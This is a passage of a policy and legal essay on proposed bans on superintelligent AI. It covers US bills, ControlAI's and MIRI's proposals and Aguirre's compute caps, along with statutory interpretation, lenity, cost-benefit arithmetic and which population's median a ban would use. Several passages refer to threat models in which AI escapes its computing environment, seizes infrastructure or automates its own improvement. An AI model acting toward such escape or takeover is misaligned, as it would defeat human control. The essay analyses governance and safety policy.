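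The difference comes from how the bills combine their conditions. S. 2938, sponsored by Hawley and Blumenthal, defines superintelligence as a system that combines reaching the human level, autonomy and self-modification, so each added condition narrows the definition. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, prohibits a system that shows any one of several characteristics, so each added characteristic broadens the ban. Reaching the human level and self-modification are both on that list, and either is enough by itself.

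A low threshold also has much milder consequences in S. 2938, where the definition of superintelligence does not determine whether someone goes to prison. According to the text on congress.wiki, the bill would create a Department of Energy programme to evaluate advanced AI. Developers could not deploy an advanced AI system without meeting their obligations under the bill, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

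Congress has legislated on AGI without restricting it. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, whose work includes analysing technologies that could make AGI possible. The provision does not limit private developers, so an imprecise idea of AGI does little harm there.

Some UK lawmakers also want to ban superintelligent AI. In a speech quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, one supporter described such AI as an uncontrollable force that could seize critical infrastructure and run influence operations. A statute that used this description would not need a human comparator, though a court would have to judge whether a system was controllable. The campaign group ControlAI has said that it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

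In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he had directed his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, because "artificial" makes the intelligence "sound fake", Common Dreams reported. If federal agencies follow this instruction, they will use the term for ordinary AI, and official usage will be little help to a court deciding what "superintelligence" means in a ban.

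### How a court might read "human"

Suppose Congress passes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as introduced, and prosecutors charge the managers of a company whose AI outperforms 70 percent of adults on four-fifths of all tasks but loses to the best specialists on almost every one. Leaving aside the precursor characteristics, the managers' guilt depends on what "human" means.

| Meaning of "human" | What the AI must beat on a task | Does the ban cover this AI? |
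|---|---|---|
| Some human | at least one person | yes |
| The typical human | the median adult | yes |
| The best human | every individual | no |
| Humanity together | what people can achieve jointly | no |

A court would probably reject the "some human" reading quickly. Almost any modern chatbot outperforms the least able person on most tasks, so under that reading a ban on superintelligence would also ban chatbots. The other three readings are all possible.

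Courts start with ordinary meaning. In *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018), for example, the Supreme Court asked what "money" ordinarily meant when Congress passed a tax law in 1937. Ordinary meaning gives limited help with "human" because the word has more than one plausible reading. Most people would agree that a horse exceeds human running speed, since it beats every sprinter. They might disagree about an animal that outruns the typical adult but loses to an Olympic finalist. AI researchers often report a "human baseline" that is the average score of the people they tested, which supports reading "human" as the typical person. But "superhuman" usually means beyond what any person can do.

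The defence could also point to the ordinary meaning of the term that the bill defines. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used a chemical weapons law against a woman who spread irritating chemicals on a rival's car, mailbox and door handle. The law's definition covered her conduct if read literally, but the Supreme Court refused to apply it, partly because nobody would ordinarily call what she used a chemical weapon. The defence could likewise argue that nobody would ordinarily apply the word "superintelligence" to a system that most specialists can beat.

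*Bond* helps the defence but is not decisive. The Court also relied on its reluctance to let federal law take over local crimes, a much weaker concern in a case about advanced AI. The prosecution would cite *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), which held that an explicit statutory definition controls even when it differs from the term's ordinary meaning, and argue that the court must follow Congress's definition of superintelligence. But that definition, unlike the one in *Digital Realty*, is unclear on the point in dispute. A court that has to choose between two meanings of "human" has good reason to prefer the one that fits the word "superintelligence".

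Sanders's phrase "smarter than any human" would probably give the defence only a little support. The Supreme Court ranked floor statements by individual legislators among the least useful kinds of legislative history in *NLRB v. SW General* (2017). Sanders's phrase is weaker evidence still, because he wrote it in a post on X almost three weeks before he introduced the bill. The prosecution could also cite his other statements, such as his remark to the Associated Press about AI that "becomes smarter than human beings".

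As evidence, the change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" has the same weakness. Courts sometimes infer a law's meaning from words Congress removed from an earlier version, as the Supreme Court did in *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987). But the summary of 3 September was never a bill before Congress, so its wording shows at most what two members were considering.

The bill's wording gives a court a reason not to read "human" as humanity together. The bill refers to "human" performance in one part of its definition and to "humanity" in the other. In *Southwest Airlines v. Saxon* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the usual presumption that different words in the same law have different meanings. If the drafters had wanted to compare AI with the combined abilities of the species, they could have written "humanity" in both parts. The main remaining readings are the typical human and the best human.

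### Lenity and the 20-year sentence

The defendants' best argument is the rule of lenity, which requires a court to resolve serious ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour, so that people do not go to prison without fair warning that their conduct was illegal. In the AI case, the court would adopt the narrower reading of the ban, which begins at the performance level of the best human.

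*United States v. Santos* (2008) is a close parallel. A federal money-laundering law, which also carried a maximum sentence of 20 years, applied to the "proceeds" of certain crimes. Congress had not defined the word, which could mean total receipts or only profits. Efrain Santos had run an illegal lottery and used some of the receipts to pay winners and helpers. A plurality of four justices found both meanings plausible and chose "profits" because it favoured the defendant. A fifth justice agreed with the result on narrower grounds. In 2009, Congress defined "proceeds" to include gross receipts. It could likewise amend an AI ban after prosecutors lost a case, but by then the company might have built the system Congress wanted to stop.

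Lenity is a last resort, however. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a defendant with a gun in the locked glove compartment of his truck was "carrying" it. The Court acknowledged some ambiguity but said lenity applies only if a "grievous" ambiguity remains after a judge has tried every other method of interpretation. A judge who thought the purpose of the AI ban clearly favoured an early trigger might therefore never consider lenity. But the evidence of purpose is mixed, since the sponsors warn about systems more powerful than people can control and never mention the typical adult.

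If a court in a criminal case read "human" to mean the best human, that meaning would normally apply to the bill's civil enforcement as well. The Supreme Court explained in *Leocal v. Ashcroft* (2004) that a statute with both criminal and non-criminal uses has to be interpreted consistently. The federal department that the bill would create could not then argue that lenity protects only people who face prison, and on that basis order a company to destroy an AI that is merely above average.

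Even under the best-human reading, the bill's definition would not match the usual meaning of superintelligence, because it requires only "most" domains or tasks, not nearly all of them. An AI that beats every human on 51 percent of tasks would meet the definition even if ordinary adults outperform the AI on the other 49 percent. Such an AI is quite possible, because AI systems' abilities vary widely across tasks.

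### Could a court strike the definition down?

The managers could also argue that the definition is too vague to enforce. Constitutional due process requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it prohibits and to limit arbitrary enforcement, as the Supreme Court explained in *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983).

A ban on AI that exceeds "human" performance specifies neither a percentile nor a reference population. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Court held an Oklahoma law with the same two gaps too vague. The law made contractors pay at least "the current rate" of daily wages in the "locality". Workers in the area earned different amounts, and the Court found that "current rate" could refer to the lowest wage, the highest or something in between. It also found no clear boundary for the "locality".

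In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that asked judges whether a type of crime posed a serious risk of injury in its "ordinary case". The Court reasoned that judges had no reliable way to identify the ordinary case and no clear measure of how much risk was enough. Judges applying the AI ban might face similar questions about who the ordinary human is and which tasks make up "most".

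The comparison with *Johnson* is imperfect, because the Court objected to measuring an imagined crime but did not doubt laws that apply a general standard, such as "substantial risk", to a defendant's real conduct. The AI ban would apply to a real system, which experts could test against real people. Criminal law also tolerates some uncertainty about degree. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Court upheld criminal penalties under antitrust law even though people could not always predict which restraints on trade a jury would find unreasonable.

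Courts also prefer to narrow a vague law rather than strike it down, if they can. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court limited a loosely worded fraud law to bribes and kickbacks, the cases at its core. A court could likewise limit the AI definition to systems that beat the best humans, the core case of superintelligence. The vagueness doctrine and the rule of lenity would then lead to the same result. A court would adopt the typical-human reading only if it found the definition clear enough that neither doctrine applied.

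The bill's mental-state requirement would give the managers limited protection. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Courts usually apply such a requirement to what defendants knew about the facts, such as the AI's test results, and not to how they understood the law. If a court decided that "human" did not mean the best human, managers who knew their AI outperformed 70 percent of adults could not rely on an honest belief that it did.

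The new department might settle the question before any prosecution by issuing a rule that specifies the comparator, which would give companies clearer notice. But since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation just because a statute is ambiguous. A rule that set the comparator at the median adult would be much safer from challenge if Congress had expressly authorised the department to define the term. A later administration could then use the same power to change the comparator, for example to the best human, without a vote in Congress.

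## Proposals that mean to stop AI at human level, and the arguments over doing so

The low threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill may be an accident of wording, but some campaigners and researchers do want AI development to stop well short of superintelligence. Three of their plans are detailed enough to compare, and none uses the median human as its trigger. They are Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, the campaign group ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, and a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence.

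### Where the three plans draw the line

Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to prohibit expert-level "full" AGI as well as superintelligence. He stresses in *Keep the Future Human* that no human performs at expert level across all tasks. He would regulate but not ban AI that performs at the average human level. His examples of that level in March 2025 were OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. By his classification, a ban set at the median human level would already have covered products on sale.

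Aguirre's hard limits apply to computation, which regulators can count far more easily than they can measure intelligence. He would cap the computation behind any model's output at 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), more than any model had used when he wrote. He would also cap a system's running speed at 10^20 FLOP per second.

Aguirre doubts that these caps alone would prevent full AGI, so he also proposes legal liability. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would have to pay for any harm even if nobody could prove they were at fault, and some individuals could face criminal liability. Developers could avoid this strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. He expects companies to hold off on full AGI until they can make it safe, because their own leaders would bear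 the risk.

ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, on the grounds that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than people. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti, ControlAI's director, defined superintelligence as AI "smarter than humans across a general range of tasks". As in the bills, "humans" could mean typical people or the most capable ones.

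The plan's safety conditions would require governments to keep AI below superhuman level at general tasks and to prevent it from improving other AI, escaping its computing environment or operating without known bounds. The condition on improving AI could apply at a much lower level of capability than the others, because a system can help design a better model while it is still worse than the typical adult at most things. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* accordingly proposes banning "precursors" such as automated AI research and hacking, as well as superintelligence itself.

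In its policy brief, ControlAI also calls for regulators to license developers whose models exceed certain compute thresholds and "general intelligence benchmarks". Someone would have to choose the threshold score on those benchmarks, and human scores are an obvious candidate. Miotti and Wasil's earlier paper, *Taking control* (2023), instead proposed a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train any AI system.

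The MIRI draft sets a very high threshold for superintelligence but a very low operative limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition depends on what the AI could do, so it needs no percentile. But Article I also bars activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, because nobody knows when further progress would produce it.

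The draft addresses that uncertainty with limits on training compute. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Developers could keep using existing models but could add no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. If someone exceeds the limits without authorisation, the parties must assume that the aim was superintelligence.

The main limit is about a third of the computation that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. So they chose a level of computation at which they expect models to be safe, with some room for error. They say they want to halt progress before anyone creates AGI that could automate AI research.

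A fixed limit on computation weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train today could be matched in four years with a training run under the limit of 10^24 FLOP. This is why the draft restricts research on better algorithms as well as large training runs.

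Some people who fear superintelligence want to slow AI development rather than stop it at a fixed point. In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, published a plan with four others to do this. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", instead of one year.

### Intended, accidental and buffer triggers

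These plans and the Sanders–Casar bill could all stop AI before superintelligence, but for different reasons. An early trigger is *intended* when drafters deliberately set a law's definition below superintelligence, as in Aguirre's ban on full AGI. It is *accidental* when sponsors mean to ban superintelligence but their wording covers a lesser system, as the unqualified "human" in the bill may do. It is a *buffer* when the law defines superintelligence at a high level of capability but sets a lower operative limit, as the MIRI draft does, so that developers have to stop before they reach the dangerous level.

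One way to tell why a law triggers early is to imagine a court reading "human" as "the best human" throughout it. If the early trigger was accidental, this reading corrects the mistake. If the legislature deliberately chose the median worker, perhaps to protect jobs, the reading defeats its purpose. If the law has a buffer like MIRI's, the reading changes nothing, because the limit of 10^24 FLOP still applies.

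The type of trigger also determines which criticisms are relevant. Scher and colleagues agree that a 10^24 FLOP model is nowhere near superintelligence, so that objection does not rebut their proposal. A critic of a buffer has to show instead that it is wider than the uncertainty justifies. Scher and colleagues point out that earlier treaties also set limits below what states already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the major naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

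A legislature could also use the median human as a buffer, but it would be an awkward one. Although regulators can estimate the computation for a training run before it starts, they can compare a model with people only once the model exists, and by then it may be well past the median.

### Could a million median workers outperform any person?

One argument for an early trigger is that human-level AI would not stay at human level in practice, even if no single copy ever got cleverer. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems that grow with computing power:

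- They can take in and produce information faster.
- They can think faster.
- They can hold and memorise far more.
- They can move from one computer to another.
- Their operators can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned.
- They can share experience with each other directly.

Suppose a company trains an AI that does office work exactly as well as the median worker, and runs a million copies at ten times human speed. In each hour, they do the work of ten million people. Because they work 168 hours a week instead of 40, they match 42 million full-time workers, about a quarter of the US labour force. If a person takes an hour to summarise a legal file, the copies can summarise ten million files in that time, which is 5,000 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year.

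No individual can match that, but running many copies helps much more with some tasks than with others. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of solving a hard problem, and the answers are easy to check. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a million copies succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000, or about 99.995 percent. But identical copies tend to make identical mistakes, and if they all start from the same wrong idea, more attempts don't help.

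When nobody can check the answers, the copies could vote. On a yes-or-no question, the majority of a million independent copies is almost certain to be right if each copy has a 60 percent chance of being right, and almost certain to be wrong if that chance is only 40 percent.

Faster AI also can't speed up some kinds of work. If a drug project needs five years of thinking and five years of clinical trials, running the AI at ten times human speed cuts the total from ten years to five and a half. Extra copies may shorten the thinking further, but patients still need the same time to respond to the drug.

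The argument is stronger if copies can share what they learn. Suppose a copy can learn a profession on the job, as a person does, and needs 10,000 hours of practice. At ten times human speed and without breaks, it finishes in about six weeks, and the company can then copy the trained version as often as it likes. If other copies learn other professions at the same time, the company soon has competent practitioners in all of them. The system may have been at the median adult's level when it met the trigger, but it would be far above that level two months later.

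This depends on an AI that learns from experience about as well as people do. Aguirre listed continual learning among the abilities that lagged in 2025. Genewein and colleagues add that an agent can't always learn to make good decisions from a record of another agent's actions.

Running so many copies would also take a lot of hardware. Aguirre estimates that the original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10^15 FLOP per second to produce text at the speed of human thought, and that a later model of similar ability needed about a tenth of that. At those rates, running a million copies at ten times human speed would take between 3 million and 30 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at full capacity. A model that reasons at length before answering needs far more. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 used around 10^20 FLOP per second to solve puzzles at the pace of one competent person.

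But these costs are falling. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload drops at least fourfold each year. If this continues for ten years, the money that runs one copy today would run about a million (4^10). A median-level system that is too expensive to copy when it first appears may therefore become affordable to copy later.

A legislature that accepts this argument could still allow median-level AI but limit how many copies a company runs together and how fast, as Aguirre's speed cap would. If the million copies formed a single system, they would exceed his cap of 10^20 FLOP per second by a factor of 30 to 300. Under the same cap, a company could run between 33,000 and 330,000 copies of a GPT-4-class model at human speed, but only one system as demanding as o3. How much such a cap protects therefore depends heavily on how efficient models become.

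### Automated AI research and late enforcement

Supporters of an early trigger also worry that human-level AI could do AI research and quickly produce something much more capable. Suppose the first doubling of AI capability takes 12 months, and each doubling also doubles the speed of research. If every doubling requires the same amount of research, they take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and any number of them would finish within 24 months. If each doubling requires twice as much research as the one before, every doubling takes 12 months.

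Nobody knows which pattern is closer to the truth. Genewein and colleagues expect growth in real systems to slow long before it becomes infinite, but they don't know when obstacles would start to slow AI research.

This argument supports a limit on automated AI research more directly than it supports a median comparator. The median adult can't do AI research, and an AI with uneven abilities could become an excellent AI researcher while still failing at many ordinary tasks. A ban that applied only once the AI passed the median on most tasks might come too late. A system could also pass the median on most tasks but contribute little to research, and the ban would then stop it even though it posed little of this danger. ControlAI's ban on automated AI research addresses the danger whatever else the system can do.

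The case for a buffer is stronger on enforcement. If a law prohibits only finished superintelligence, no one clearly violates it until they have built such a system. Lawmakers can also prohibit attempts, but prosecutors then have to prove what a developer was trying to build. The MIRI draft avoids this difficulty by treating any unauthorised run above its limits as an attempt.

Scher and colleagues give a practical reason to act before a dangerous model exists. To prevent its creation, governments only have to monitor large training runs. Once it exists, they also have to control everyone who might run it, which is much more intrusive. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), nobody can reliably recall every copy. Aguirre adds that a developer who has spent a fortune on a system will be under enormous pressure to use it, and that others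 may steal the system.

A buffer therefore has to be wide enough to allow for the delay between noticing a danger and stopping it, and for errors in predicting a model's abilities. This does not show that the limit should be set at the median human. If regulators could reliably predict those abilities and stop a training run within hours, they could set the limit much closer to superintelligence.

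### What would an early ban cost?

The most serious objection to an early trigger is that it would delay medical and economic benefits from AI that is useful but far from superintelligent. An AI as good as the median doctor could help people who rarely see a doctor, but a ban at that level would block it.

Aguirre replies that narrower tools can provide most of these benefits. AlphaFold, for example, used about 100,000 times less computation than GPT-4, and he argues that medical researchers with good tools can make enormous progress. The MIRI draft allows exemptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles. But neither reply fully addresses the patient without a doctor, who needs something closer to a general practitioner than a research tool.

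Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He argues that if people wait until AGI is safe, almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits. But around 60 million people die each year, so about 600 million would die during a ten-year ban, and AI might have saved some of them. Scher and colleagues are prepared for a halt that lasts decades.

Whether an early ban saves lives overall depends on how much it reduces the risk of human extinction. For a rough calculation, suppose human-level AI would prevent one death in three, and the ban delays it by ten years. The delay would result in 200 million deaths that AI would have prevented. With about 8 billion people alive, the ban would have to reduce the probability of extinction by 2.5 percentage points to save as many lives on average. If AI would prevent only one death in thirty, the required reduction falls to 0.25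 points. Anyone who also counts future generations will accept a long delay for a much smaller reduction.

A ban with an early trigger should also be compared with one that has a later trigger, not only with no ban. Suppose a ban that begins at superintelligence would reduce the risk by 4 points and one that begins at the median human would reduce it by 5. The earlier ban then reduces the risk by only one more point, which has to outweigh all the extra benefits it delays. In the example with 200 million lives, it doesn't. The numbers are invented, but they show why supporters of an early trigger need to explain why a later one would fail, as Scher and colleagues do in their argument about enforcement.

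*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* favours restraint despite these drawbacks. It argues that a wiser and better-coordinated civilisation would probably hold back AI capabilities considerably, especially as systems came close to transforming society. It also supports building the means to slow down before anyone knows whether they will be needed, which has much smaller drawbacks than an immediate ban.

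A median trigger could also make existing products illegal. The MIRI draft has a similar problem, because Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. They would let people keep using these models and prevent only large changes to them. A statute with a median trigger could include a similar exemption, but companies could then keep selling an old model while the law prohibited a safer replacement with the same abilities.

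### Who would support an early ban?

A ban on superintelligence can attract people who like today's AI and want it to improve. A ban that took effect at human level would lose some of them. Its legitimacy would also be questionable if its sponsors relied on support for a ban on superintelligence. Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence asked for a ban on AI that can significantly outperform all humans, which does not commit them to a ban on AI that outperforms the typical worker.

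Scher and colleagues cite the Statement and present their agreement as what such a prohibition "could look like in practice". That is a reasonable claim about enforcement, but some signatories might reject a limit below models already in use. Supporters of a buffer should explain it openly instead of treating the signatures as approval of it.

An early trigger could, however, attract other supporters. Scher and colleagues note that a halt would also reduce the risk of mass unemployment and misuse, so people could support it even if they don't believe AI might escape human control. A limit at the median worker's level is more relevant to a worker who fears losing a job to AI than a limit at superintelligence. A legislature that relied on this support would be setting the trigger at that level deliberately, and would need to defend the ban as employment policy.

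International agreement would probably also be harder, because a lower limit makes each country give up more valuable AI and increases what it can gain by cheating. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that governments would cooperate if they believed that superintelligence anywhere threatened their own survival, and that even a leader who disagreed would hesitate to defy a coalition of major powers. This reasoning is more persuasive for superintelligence than for median-level AI. A government could accept that building superintelligence would be suicidal and still regard an AI with the abilities of a typical office worker as an ordinary commercial product.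 Before it agreed to an earlier limit, other governments would also have to convince it that a safety margin below superintelligence was necessary.

Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, objects that a ban would concentrate power in governments. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he argues that nobody can prove superintelligence safe without building it, so a ban that lasts until it is proven safe would require an officially approved place to build it. The plans partly confirm his prediction. Aguirre describes *A Narrow Path* as directing all frontier AI development through a single international body, and Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting their restrictions. They reply that the current path is worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence.

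A final objection is that superintelligence is too speculative to ban. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that even AGI may turn out to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones. If superintelligence is impossible, a ban on superintelligence alone does very little harm, because nobody could build what it prohibits. A buffer does more harm, since it stops systems that people can build and would want to use.

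Scher and colleagues argue that governments should not accept even a 10 percent chance of extinction, and they cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. But the survey asked respondents to assume that someone develops AI that outperforms humans on all tasks. A sceptic who gives that a one-in-five chance would lower a 10 percent estimate to 2 percent. A ban that removed all of that risk would still fall short of the 2.5-point reduction needed in the medical example, if human-level AI could have saved the lives in that example without superintelligence arriving.

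## Whose median: all adults, educated workers or test-takers

A legislature that sets its trigger at the median, by choice or by accident, must also decide whose median it means. There are at least six candidates: all the world's adults, the adults of one country, adults with a given level of schooling, employed workers, the people who practise each task, and the people who took an AI benchmark. Depending on the choice, the ban could apply to any AI that reads well enough to find the right link on a website, or only to one that drafts contracts as well as a working lawyer.

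### All adults worldwide

Read literally, "the median human" is the median of all the world's adults. That reading suits a treaty because it doesn't favour any one country's population, but nobody has measured the world's median adult on a broad set of cognitive tasks.

The nearest data come from the Survey of Adult Skills, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs about once a decade. *Unequal Skills, Unequal Lives* (2025), a presentation by the OECD analyst Meierkord, describes the 2023 round, in which about 160,000 people took a two-hour assessment. They represent 673 million people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies, or roughly one in eight of the more than 5 billion people in that age range worldwide. No country in Africa or South Asia took part, and neither did China.

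The survey also excludes people over 65, who are adults under any ordinary statute. People aged 55 to 65 already have the lowest scores in most participating countries, so adding older people would probably lower the median. Most countries outside the survey publish literacy rates, but these only separate people who can read and write a simple statement from those who can't. They don't measure how well the median person reads, or any planning or reasoning ability.

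Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to fill the gap by extrapolation. They start with test questions that have published human success rates, including some from international school tests. For each question, they give a language model a description of the people who took the test and the share who answered correctly. The model then predicts what share of the world's population would succeed, allowing for differences in age, schooling, language and health. They convert that share, *p*, into a difficulty level:

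*L* = −log_*B*(*p*)

Each ability has its own estimated base *B*. If *B* is 10, a question that half the world can answer is at level 0.3, and one that only one person in 8 billion can answer is at level 9.9. A median comparator is therefore near the bottom of this scale and a best-human comparator is at the top.

Romero and colleagues tested the method by predicting the results of a full sample from those of subgroups, and they report low errors for the best versions. Nobody can test the worldwide figures this way, because no worldwide sample exists. A statute that relied on this method would also use one AI model to help set the standard for judging another.

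### The adults of one country

A national legislature would more naturally mean adults in its own country. For participating countries, the OECD survey can locate the median in literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving (reaching a goal in a changing situation without a ready-made method). Each scale runs from 0 to 500. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* gives average scores of 260 for literacy (standard deviation 55) and 263 for numeracy (standard deviation 58).

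The survey also divides scores into levels, and about a quarter of adults are at Level 1 or below in literacy, with a similar share in numeracy. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* counts anyone at those levels in either subject as low-skilled. On average, 31 percent of adults fit that definition, and they typically struggle with tasks such as filling in basic forms.

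Suppose an AI scores 276 in literacy, the lowest score in Level 3. Adults at that level can compare several pieces of information from long texts and judge how credible they are. Ireland's Central Statistics Office publishes the share of adults at each level in every participating country. Adding the shares below Level 3 gives the percentage of a country's adults that the AI outperforms.

| Population | Mean literacy | Mean numeracy | Low-skilled adults | Adults below 276 in literacy |
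|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 296 | 294 | 15% | 29% |
| Japan | 289 | 291 | 13% | 35% |
| Germany | 266 | 273 | 26% | 50% |
| OECD average | 260 | 263 | 31% | 57% |
| United States | 258 | 249 | 37% | 57% |
| Portugal | 235 | 238 | 48% | 76% |
| Chile | 218 | 214 | 61% | 83% |

The same AI reads well below the level of the median adult in Japan, at the level of the median adult in Germany, and better than five out of six adults in Chile. If every country banned AI that read better than its own median adult, this system would be legal in Japan but illegal in Chile. A developer could avoid the ban by moving to the country with the most skilled readers.

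The difference is also large in practical terms. The median Japanese adult is at Level 3. In Chile, 53 percent of adults score below 226 points, so the median adult is at Level 1. Adults at Level 1 can find information on a page when the question points clearly to it, but only if the text is short and has few distractions.

For the OECD average, the published mean and standard deviation put the AI (276 − 260) / 55 = 0.29 standard deviations above the mean. On a normal curve, that is ahead of 61 percent of adults rather than 57. Real scores don't follow the curve exactly, because a group of very weak readers pulls the mean down. If scores are spread evenly within Level 2, the median is about 264, four points above the mean. A statute that used "the average adult" could therefore set a slightly lower threshold than one that used "the median adult".

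Drafters also have to decide which residents count. In 2023 the OECD began including people who didn't know the local language well enough to complete the survey's questionnaire. They answered a few questions about themselves in their own language, and statisticians used the answers to estimate their scores. Of this group, 91 percent were born abroad and 31 percent had a post-secondary qualification, so their low estimated scores often reflect an unfamiliar language rather than poor education.

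Leaving this group out affects a median less than a mean. The group makes up 1.7 percent of respondents, so even if all of them were at the very bottom, leaving them out would raise the median by less than one percentile point. In Denmark, where they make up 5.3 percent, it would raise the median by almost three points.

A national median also changes over time. The OECD's *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults* reports that average literacy among people aged 25 to 64 fell by 9 points between the survey's first cycle and 2023. In the United States, it fell by 12 points, according to the OECD's *Insights and Interpretations* (2024). The OECD advises some caution with these comparisons because it changed the test between cycles.

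If the fall is real, an AI that matched the average adult in the first cycle would have outperformed about 56 percent of adults in 2023, assuming a normal curve and a standard deviation of 55. It could have become illegal without any change to its abilities, because people read less well. A legislature could prevent this by naming the survey year in the statute.

### Adults with a given level of schooling

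A schooling requirement removes many of the weakest scorers. Burnell and colleagues use a human sample with at least an upper secondary (high-school) education. They reason that real-world work needs knowledge and abilities that people usually develop fully in adulthood and improve through formal education.

Their protocol also calls for the tasks to be private, so that the AI can't have learned the answers during training, and for an independent party to audit the tasks and results. The people in the sample complete the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. Evaluators then calculate an overall score on each cognitive faculty for every person and for the AI.

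For very capable systems, Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile of the sample. They considered requiring the AI to match the best score in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. A maximum also depends on how many people take the test. The best of 100 people is, on average, at about the 99th percentile of the population, and the best of 10,000 is at about the 99.99th. If a law used the best score in a sample, its threshold would tend to rise as the regulator tested more people, whereas a larger sample only makes the estimate of the median more accurate.

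A regulator couldn't apply the whole protocol yet. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (awareness and control of one's own thinking). They also leave open which country's population the sample should represent, and adults with the same level of education can differ widely in literacy between countries. According to the OECD, Finns whose education ended at upper secondary level average 288 points in literacy, compared with 249 for university-educated Chileans. The Finnish average is higher than that of university-educated adults in 19 of the 31 participating countries and economies.

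A schooling requirement would raise the threshold because adults without upper secondary education average about 207 points in literacy, compared with 259 for everyone aged 25 to 64. If we assume for illustration that a fifth of adults lack that education, the rest average (259 − 0.2 × 207) / 0.8 = 272 points. If the median also rises by 13 points, the median adult who meets the requirement is at about the 59th percentile of all adults.

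Requiring a university-level education raises the threshold further. The OECD found that 60 percent of adults with tertiary education reach Level 3 in literacy, compared with 12 percent of those who did not complete upper secondary school. The AI that scores 276 therefore outperforms 88 percent of the least educated group but only 40 percent of the most educated, which puts it below the median graduate even though it is above the median of all adults.

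The share of people aged 25 to 34 with tertiary education rose from 27 percent in 2000 to 48 percent in 2021, so "graduates" now covers a much broader group. A looser phrase, such as the "well-educated adult" that Hendrycks and colleagues use, would leave a court to choose the level of education as well as the country.

### Employed workers

A law meant to protect jobs might compare AI with the median worker. On general skills, that standard is probably only slightly higher than one based on the median adult.

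In the OECD data, three in ten low-skilled adults are outside the labour market, compared with two in ten medium-skilled adults. Low-skilled people make up 31 percent of all adults. If the most skilled adults participate at the same rate as the medium group, low-skilled people make up 28 percent of the labour force, and the median person in the labour force is at only about the 52nd percentile of all adults.

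The drafter would still have to decide how to count workers. The labour force, unlike "employed workers", includes unemployed people looking for work. A law could also count each worker equally or weight workers by hours or pay. Low-skilled workers earn about $5 an hour less than medium-skilled ones, so weighting by pay would raise the threshold a little.

AI could also shift the median by changing who is employed. If AI replaced the least skilled tenth of workers and they left the workforce, the new median worker would be the one formerly at the 55th percentile. The threshold would rise as AI took more jobs, which is the opposite of what a law protecting workers should do. A fixed survey year would also solve this problem.

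Tests of general skills also leave out most of what people do at work. The OECD survey can show how well the median worker reads, but not how well a nurse assesses a patient or an electrician plans the wiring of a house.

### Practitioners of each task

None of the populations discussed so far is a demanding baseline for specialist tasks. The median adult scores close to zero at planning a heart operation or reading X-rays, so an AI needs only a beginner's skill to pass.

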